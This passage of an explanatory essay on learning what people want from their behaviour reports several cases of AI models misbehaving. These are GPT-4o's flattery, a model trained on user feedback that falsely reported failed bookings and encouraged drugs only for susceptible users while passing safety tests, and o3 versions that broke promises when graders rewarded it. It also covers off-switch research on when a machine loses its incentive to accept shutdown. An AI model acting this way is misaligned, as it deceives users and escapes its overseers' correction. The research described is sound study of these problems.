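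That is a commercial success, but viewing time is another measure of engagement. In the model with the two-sided user, it would rise whether the videos became better or just harder to stop watching. The method also assumes that people always act to maximise their total satisfaction, so it can detect when a reader stops clicking on bad headlines, but it counts someone who regrets an evening of scrolling and does the same the next night as satisfied. The researchers had no direct reports of satisfaction to check against. A better test would have been to ask a random sample of viewers the next morning whether they were glad to have watched.

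### The GPT-4o update

Asking people for explicit judgements, such as thumbs-up ratings, doesn't remove the problem either. Those ratings contributed to the best-known failure of this kind in a chatbot.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse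 in some cases.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the total is a weighted average, the honest answer scores higher as long as the thumbs reward has less than 40% of the weight. Several small shifts in the balance can together take it past that point, and training will then favour flattery everywhere.

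OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to some users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

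By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

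This failure affected real users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI didn't report training the same model without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery that reward caused.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that training on approval could produce behaviour much worse than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained Llama on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

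In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the failed attempt, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted by drugs or violence and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

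Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A model that treats both groups alike loses reward with one of them, so training favours a model that can tell them apart. Personalisation usually means this kind of adjustment, so it is hard to prevent the harmful version by discouraging personalisation in general.

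The harmful behaviour was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on those tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model unexpectedly switched from lying about the ticket to talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

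The researchers instructed the simulated users to give these ratings, so the results show what training on such ratings can do, not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues chose not to involve real users, partly on ethical grounds. Their models are also much less capable than today's. The effect isn't limited to one small model, though, because they found similar behaviour in another with more than three times as many weights (27 billion).

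### How real users rate disempowering answers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Anthropic and university researchers, supports part of this picture with evidence from real conversations. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values, which they call disempowerment. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared a partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a romance and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

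Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of bereavement or abuse.

The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. In many of those lower-rated conversations, users showed signs of regret. One who had sent a message drafted by Claude later wrote, "it wasn't me". People can disapprove of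 a harm they notice, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it, so their rating doesn't reflect the harm.

These ratings came from users who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A user may give a thumbs-up to a moving conversation about their marriage because it was warm, regardless of how it affected their judgement.

Developers combine users' ratings with other signals, so training may not encourage such answers even when users approve of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little as the number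 of answers to select from increased. This is a better result than users' ratings alone would suggest, but a reward model meant to protect users should have lowered the share.

### Models that side with the grader

Williams and colleagues' model exploited the people who rated it. A more general worry is that a model may learn to pursue high scores from whatever grades it, whether a person, a reward model or a test program. This is hard to observe because a model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Tom's wishes were hard to infer from his use of the stairs for the same reason.

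Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what a grader rewards from what company leaders prefer by changing what models believed about each. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made two copies of a model. They trained one on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and behave accordingly.

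They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though more clearly in some tests than in others. Its choices changed much less over the same period when the documents contained conflicting preferences from two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available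 OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

No users took part in these experiments, and the o3 versions were not the ones OpenAI released. The training also relied on graders rather than everyday reactions. Still, the result matters for any system that learns from people's behaviour. Composer's unnecessary questions exploited a flaw in one reward, which engineers could repair. A model that has learned to look for whatever earns approval may respond to such a repair by working out what the new reward favours.

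### The case for behavioural signals

Observing behaviour has advantages over asking people what they want. Anyone can say they want documentaries, but watching one takes an evening, so it is easier to give a false impression in a survey than through months of choices. People may also tell researchers what they think they ought to say, or fail to predict what they will enjoy. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements for reasons like these. Milli and colleagues' results give some support to this caution about statements, since the tweets people said they wanted left out much of what their opponents had to say.

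Platforms also have far more clicks than survey answers, and without clicks they would know very little about many of their users. Milli and colleagues suggest keeping engagement but giving stated preferences more weight. They report that many platforms already use survey answers to train a model that predicts how users would answer about other posts. Experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that including these predictions in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. In another experiment on Twitter, moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked or shared posts. Serving people's considered wishes may therefore harm platforms less than they fear.

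Developers can also measure behaviour over longer periods. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse lengthens a session, but the reflective side decides whether to start one, so whether people return is better evidence of benefit than how long they stay. The single user in the earlier table leaves only when the benefit has fallen to zero, which is too late to be much of a warning. But real users differ in how much they get from each item. With the same *W* and *q*, someone who gets an average of 1.5 from each item would leave once *p* passed 1/2, while the user who gets 2 would stay until it passed 2/3. A platform that tracked both would see the first user leave while the second was still getting some benefit. The model leaves out people who open an app by habit, and their return is only weak evidence of benefit.

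Signals from users also helped OpenAI discover its mistake with GPT-4o. The update had passed tests designed by experts, and its behaviour became clear only after two days of ordinary use. OpenAI plans to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which should catch flattery that people enjoy at first but tire of within days.

Surveying users a month later would do less for people whose views the system itself has changed. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the users who had acted on beliefs that Claude wrongly confirmed went on believing them, so they might well say they were satisfied. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who comes to love the conspiracy theories he once hated, raises the same problem. For cases like these, a developer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the user's approval. An airline's records can show whether a ticket exists, and a doctor or a fact-checker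 can judge whether a claim is true.

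## What should a system do when it is unsure what a person wants?

An airline's records can show that a ticket exists, but not whether the traveller wanted to go. When a system is unsure what a person wants, it has to act on its best guess, ask the person, or wait and give them a chance to stop it. Uncertainty gives the system a good reason to ask or wait, but that reason can disappear if the system misjudges its own uncertainty.

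### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and never observes its score during the game, so it can do well only by working out what the person wants. Inverse reward design applies the same idea to a reward that someone has written down.

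The machine's score depends on what the person wants rather than on whether they approve, so unlike a model trained on approval, it gains nothing by fooling them.

The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose a guest who wants tea has to use the kettle, while a guest who would accept any hot drink is equally likely to use the kettle or the coffee machine. If a robot starts with equal odds and sees the guest switch on the kettle, it should give tea a two-thirds chance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a limit of this kind remains even if the person never makes a mistake. A guest who knows that the robot is learning can get past the limit by holding up the tea bags first, which would be pointless if they were alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games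 than earlier work had. In its solutions, the person teaches in this way, and the robot achieves more for the person by interpreting the actions as teaching.

### Why an unsure machine accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person stop it.

Suppose an assistant finds a non-refundable course for the Spanish learner. It estimates a 70% chance that the course is worth 10 points to the learner and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Its options are worth:

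Book at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

Drop the idea: 0

Propose it, if the learner always decides correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Proposing gains 4.5 points over booking, which is the expected loss the learner would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The same reasoning applies to a literal off switch, since a sensible person presses it only when stopping is better.

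Real people make mistakes, and the machine may become more confident. The table shows what happens if the learner decides correctly 80% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the course is good | Book at once | Propose, learner always right | Propose, learner right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 7.89 |

At 70% confidence, the machine should still defer to a learner who sometimes makes mistakes. At 99%, booking the course without asking has a better expected outcome, unless the learner is right more than about 98.5% of the time.

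If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

incentive to defer = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the overruling were random.

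Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

### When the machine's model is wrong

All of this depends on the probabilities the machine assigns to possible goals. Suppose the assistant considers only two goals, passing an exam and talking to the in-laws, and the course has some value under both. In fact the learner is saving for the flight to visit them. Neither goal on the assistant's list makes the course a bad idea, so it can only interpret "stop" as a mistake by the learner. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the machine's reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command, just when people most need it to obey.

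More data can make this worse by leaving the machine nearly certain of the wrong goal, as the Spanish learner's thirty evenings showed.

One answer is to make the machine's uncertainty accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little, so designers can't solve the problem just by making robots less certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine needs some uncertainty to defer to them, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

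Another reply is to lean towards obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do better by following orders. It recommends approximations that err on the side of obedience, for example by giving the robot a more complex model than it seems to need. Carey wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This approach seems the safest of the three for a real off switch, because the switch doesn't rely on the part of the system it is meant to correct. However, the machine will also obey some mistaken commands.

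"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a further gap in its model, which assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information about the reward. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

For everyday tasks, what a system should do depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that an agent should begin a plan that might have large effects, but pause to get more information before any action that would destroy options. For example, a shopping agent could compare prices and fill the basket without asking, then stop before paying.

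### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The grid has 11 by 10 by 10 positions and ten types of block, counting air, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for every correct placement or removal and lose a point for every wrong one.

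An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that it was trying to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from one very noisy score.

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from choosing what to do. A neural network uses both players' past actions to predict the person's next action and the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house. A planning program then simulates possible moves and scores them using these predictions. If a position has an 80% chance of being stone, placing stone there earns 0.6 points on average. At 40%, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait until the person has built more.

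The researchers trained the assistant with simulated people based on 18 building sessions by five volunteers. Models that assumed people make near-optimal choices predicted the volunteers' actions badly, and assistants trained with those models performed worst. The best model combined imitation of the volunteers with planning. Working alone, it finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

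Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted the person's next action and carried it out when confident, as code completion does. The other had further training to copy an expert human helper. These are the results with the best simulated person:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
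| None | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they built alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. Nobody told them which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the other wrong ones itself.

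The assistant trained with assistance games did much better than the one trained by imitation, but the imitating assistant had learned from only nine sessions with an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left, so the study can't show that assistance games beat the usual way of training chatbots. The training program could also score every block because it had the blueprint, whereas informal goals don't come with one.

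One proposal for chatbots is to have one language model play a user with a written task and another judge the finished conversation against that task. The assistant wouldn't see the task description, so it would benefit from asking the user about it. Composer's questions helped it avoid penalties, whereas here a question would help the assistant only by improving the result. The scheme relies on language models to imitate users and judge success, so the assistant could learn to exploit their mistakes.

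### Choosing what to ask

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) describes a robot that works out which parts of a task its teacher neglected. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to their own body. A robot that took every demonstration literally would treat that accidental distance as a preference.

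The method starts from a diagnosis, based on earlier work, of which features the person taught well, which they left underspecified, and which are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the underspecified ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones matter very little. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pair with the greatest

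information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want the mug kept at a distance or brought close, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it shows two movements that differ only in this respect, and people pick the one they want 90% of the time, its uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits on average, an information gain of 0.53 bits. If the movements differ only in their distance from the laptop, and the robot already knows what the person prefers there, it learns almost nothing from the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) found that choosing questions by information gain also makes them easy to answer, since a choice that leaves people guessing reveals little.

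Merker and colleagues' robot also explains which feature it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on it. In simulations without these explanations, the corrected starting estimate improved on the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

Twelve people then tried all four combinations of corrected or uncorrected estimates, with or without explanations. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks per combination. The researchers had six hypotheses:

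| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimates help the robot recover the reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations help the robot recover the reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
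| People prefer having explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

The corrected estimates and the explanations also strengthened each other's effects. But the researchers gave the robot the true list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify those features itself. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. Inferring a goal that people have just been given is easier than discovering what they want in their own kitchens.

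The explanations also have drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't include how much weight to give that feature relative to the rest.

### When is a question worth asking?

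A question interrupts the person, and a wrong guess may cost them more. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence in its best guess, *G* the value of a correct action, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worth *G* − *c* and guessing is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The assistant should therefore ask when

c < (1 − p) × (G + L)

| Task | Correct action | Wrong action | Cost of asking | Ask if confidence is below |
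|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable train ticket | +5 | −20 | 1 | 96% |
| Choose the layout of a draft | +2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

The person's answer can also be wrong. If there are two options and the answer is right 90% of the time, the thresholds fall to 86% and 57%. A question is more valuable if its answer applies repeatedly. An assistant that is 95% sure of someone's preferred layout shouldn't ask if it is writing only one draft, but if the same preference applies to the next fifty, asking once loses 1 point and saves an expected 7.5.

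*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds a comparison like this into an assistant. A language model proposes several questions. For each question, the assistant estimates how well it could act after each possible answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It compares the best question with acting immediately. The calculation assumes that the assistant will act after one answer, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only together with another.

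The formula is simple, but the assistant has to estimate all the numbers in it, as with Gumbo's similar rule for suggestions. Training can also bias an assistant against asking. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that when developers reward highly rated single answers, a clarifying question looks like a failure to answer.

### Are preferences the right target?

Assistance games assume that the person knows the shared reward. A post on this assumption, *learning known information when the information is not*, objects that people have only partial preferences, which are clear only in familiar situations and which somebody must combine into a whole. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a general assistant shouldn't aim at preferences at all, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. Most research has avoided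 the issue. A 2026 review, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences.

A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. Suppose someone spends every Sunday morning cooking lunch. If they do it for the food, an assistant could help by ordering something better. If they do it to spend time with their daughter, ordering lunch would spoil the morning. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others.

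Some choices may also have no ranking to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe people as evaluating options by different values, weighing those values against each other where they can, and then deciding. Someone choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near their parents may be unable to weigh the pay against being close to family. If the two jobs were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A reward function has to give each job a number, so either one job scores higher or the two are scored as equal.

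Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would infer the values behind a person's choices using a structured model of human decisions that draws on language models' knowledge of what words such as "helpful" mean. They would also assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices made after longer thought. They hope this will help distinguish what people want from what they do by mistake, which is impossible from behaviour alone.

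The assistant would follow standards of conduct that the people affected negotiate and agree on. One suggested starting point is that a good assistant stays uncertain about what someone wants and doesn't claim to know the best answer to a hard choice. It gives people's values priority over passing requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tests one way of collecting such standards. People describe what matters in a given situation on "values cards", then judge which card is wiser. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards, but this doesn't prove that a model trained on them would behave better.

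Edelman and colleagues summarise several answers from defenders of preference learning. Economists can separate the preferences people show from those that reflect their real interests, or ignore choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others correct preferences for bias and missing information, or include people's preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish not to want a cigarette. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as bias or full information, and that preferences can't settle this.

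Edelman and colleagues are right, but their own approach needs similar judgements about what counts as a value and what is merely a craving. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any method has to bring in such assumptions. The practical advantage of describing values explicitly is that people can inspect and dispute them, as Tempo's users did when they edited their goals. Preference learning already has working systems, whereas Edelman and colleagues concede that their alternative is still mostly theoretical.

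The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can be appropriate for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They also note that people who compare chatbot answers for developers usually judge them against a standard such as harmlessness, rather than by their own preferences.

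Someone deciding whether to change careers is a harder case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interactions like these, so an assistant that asks "Which job would you prefer?" may help create the answer it records. Asking what the person hopes each job would give them is safer, because they can examine their reasons before the assistant recommends anything.
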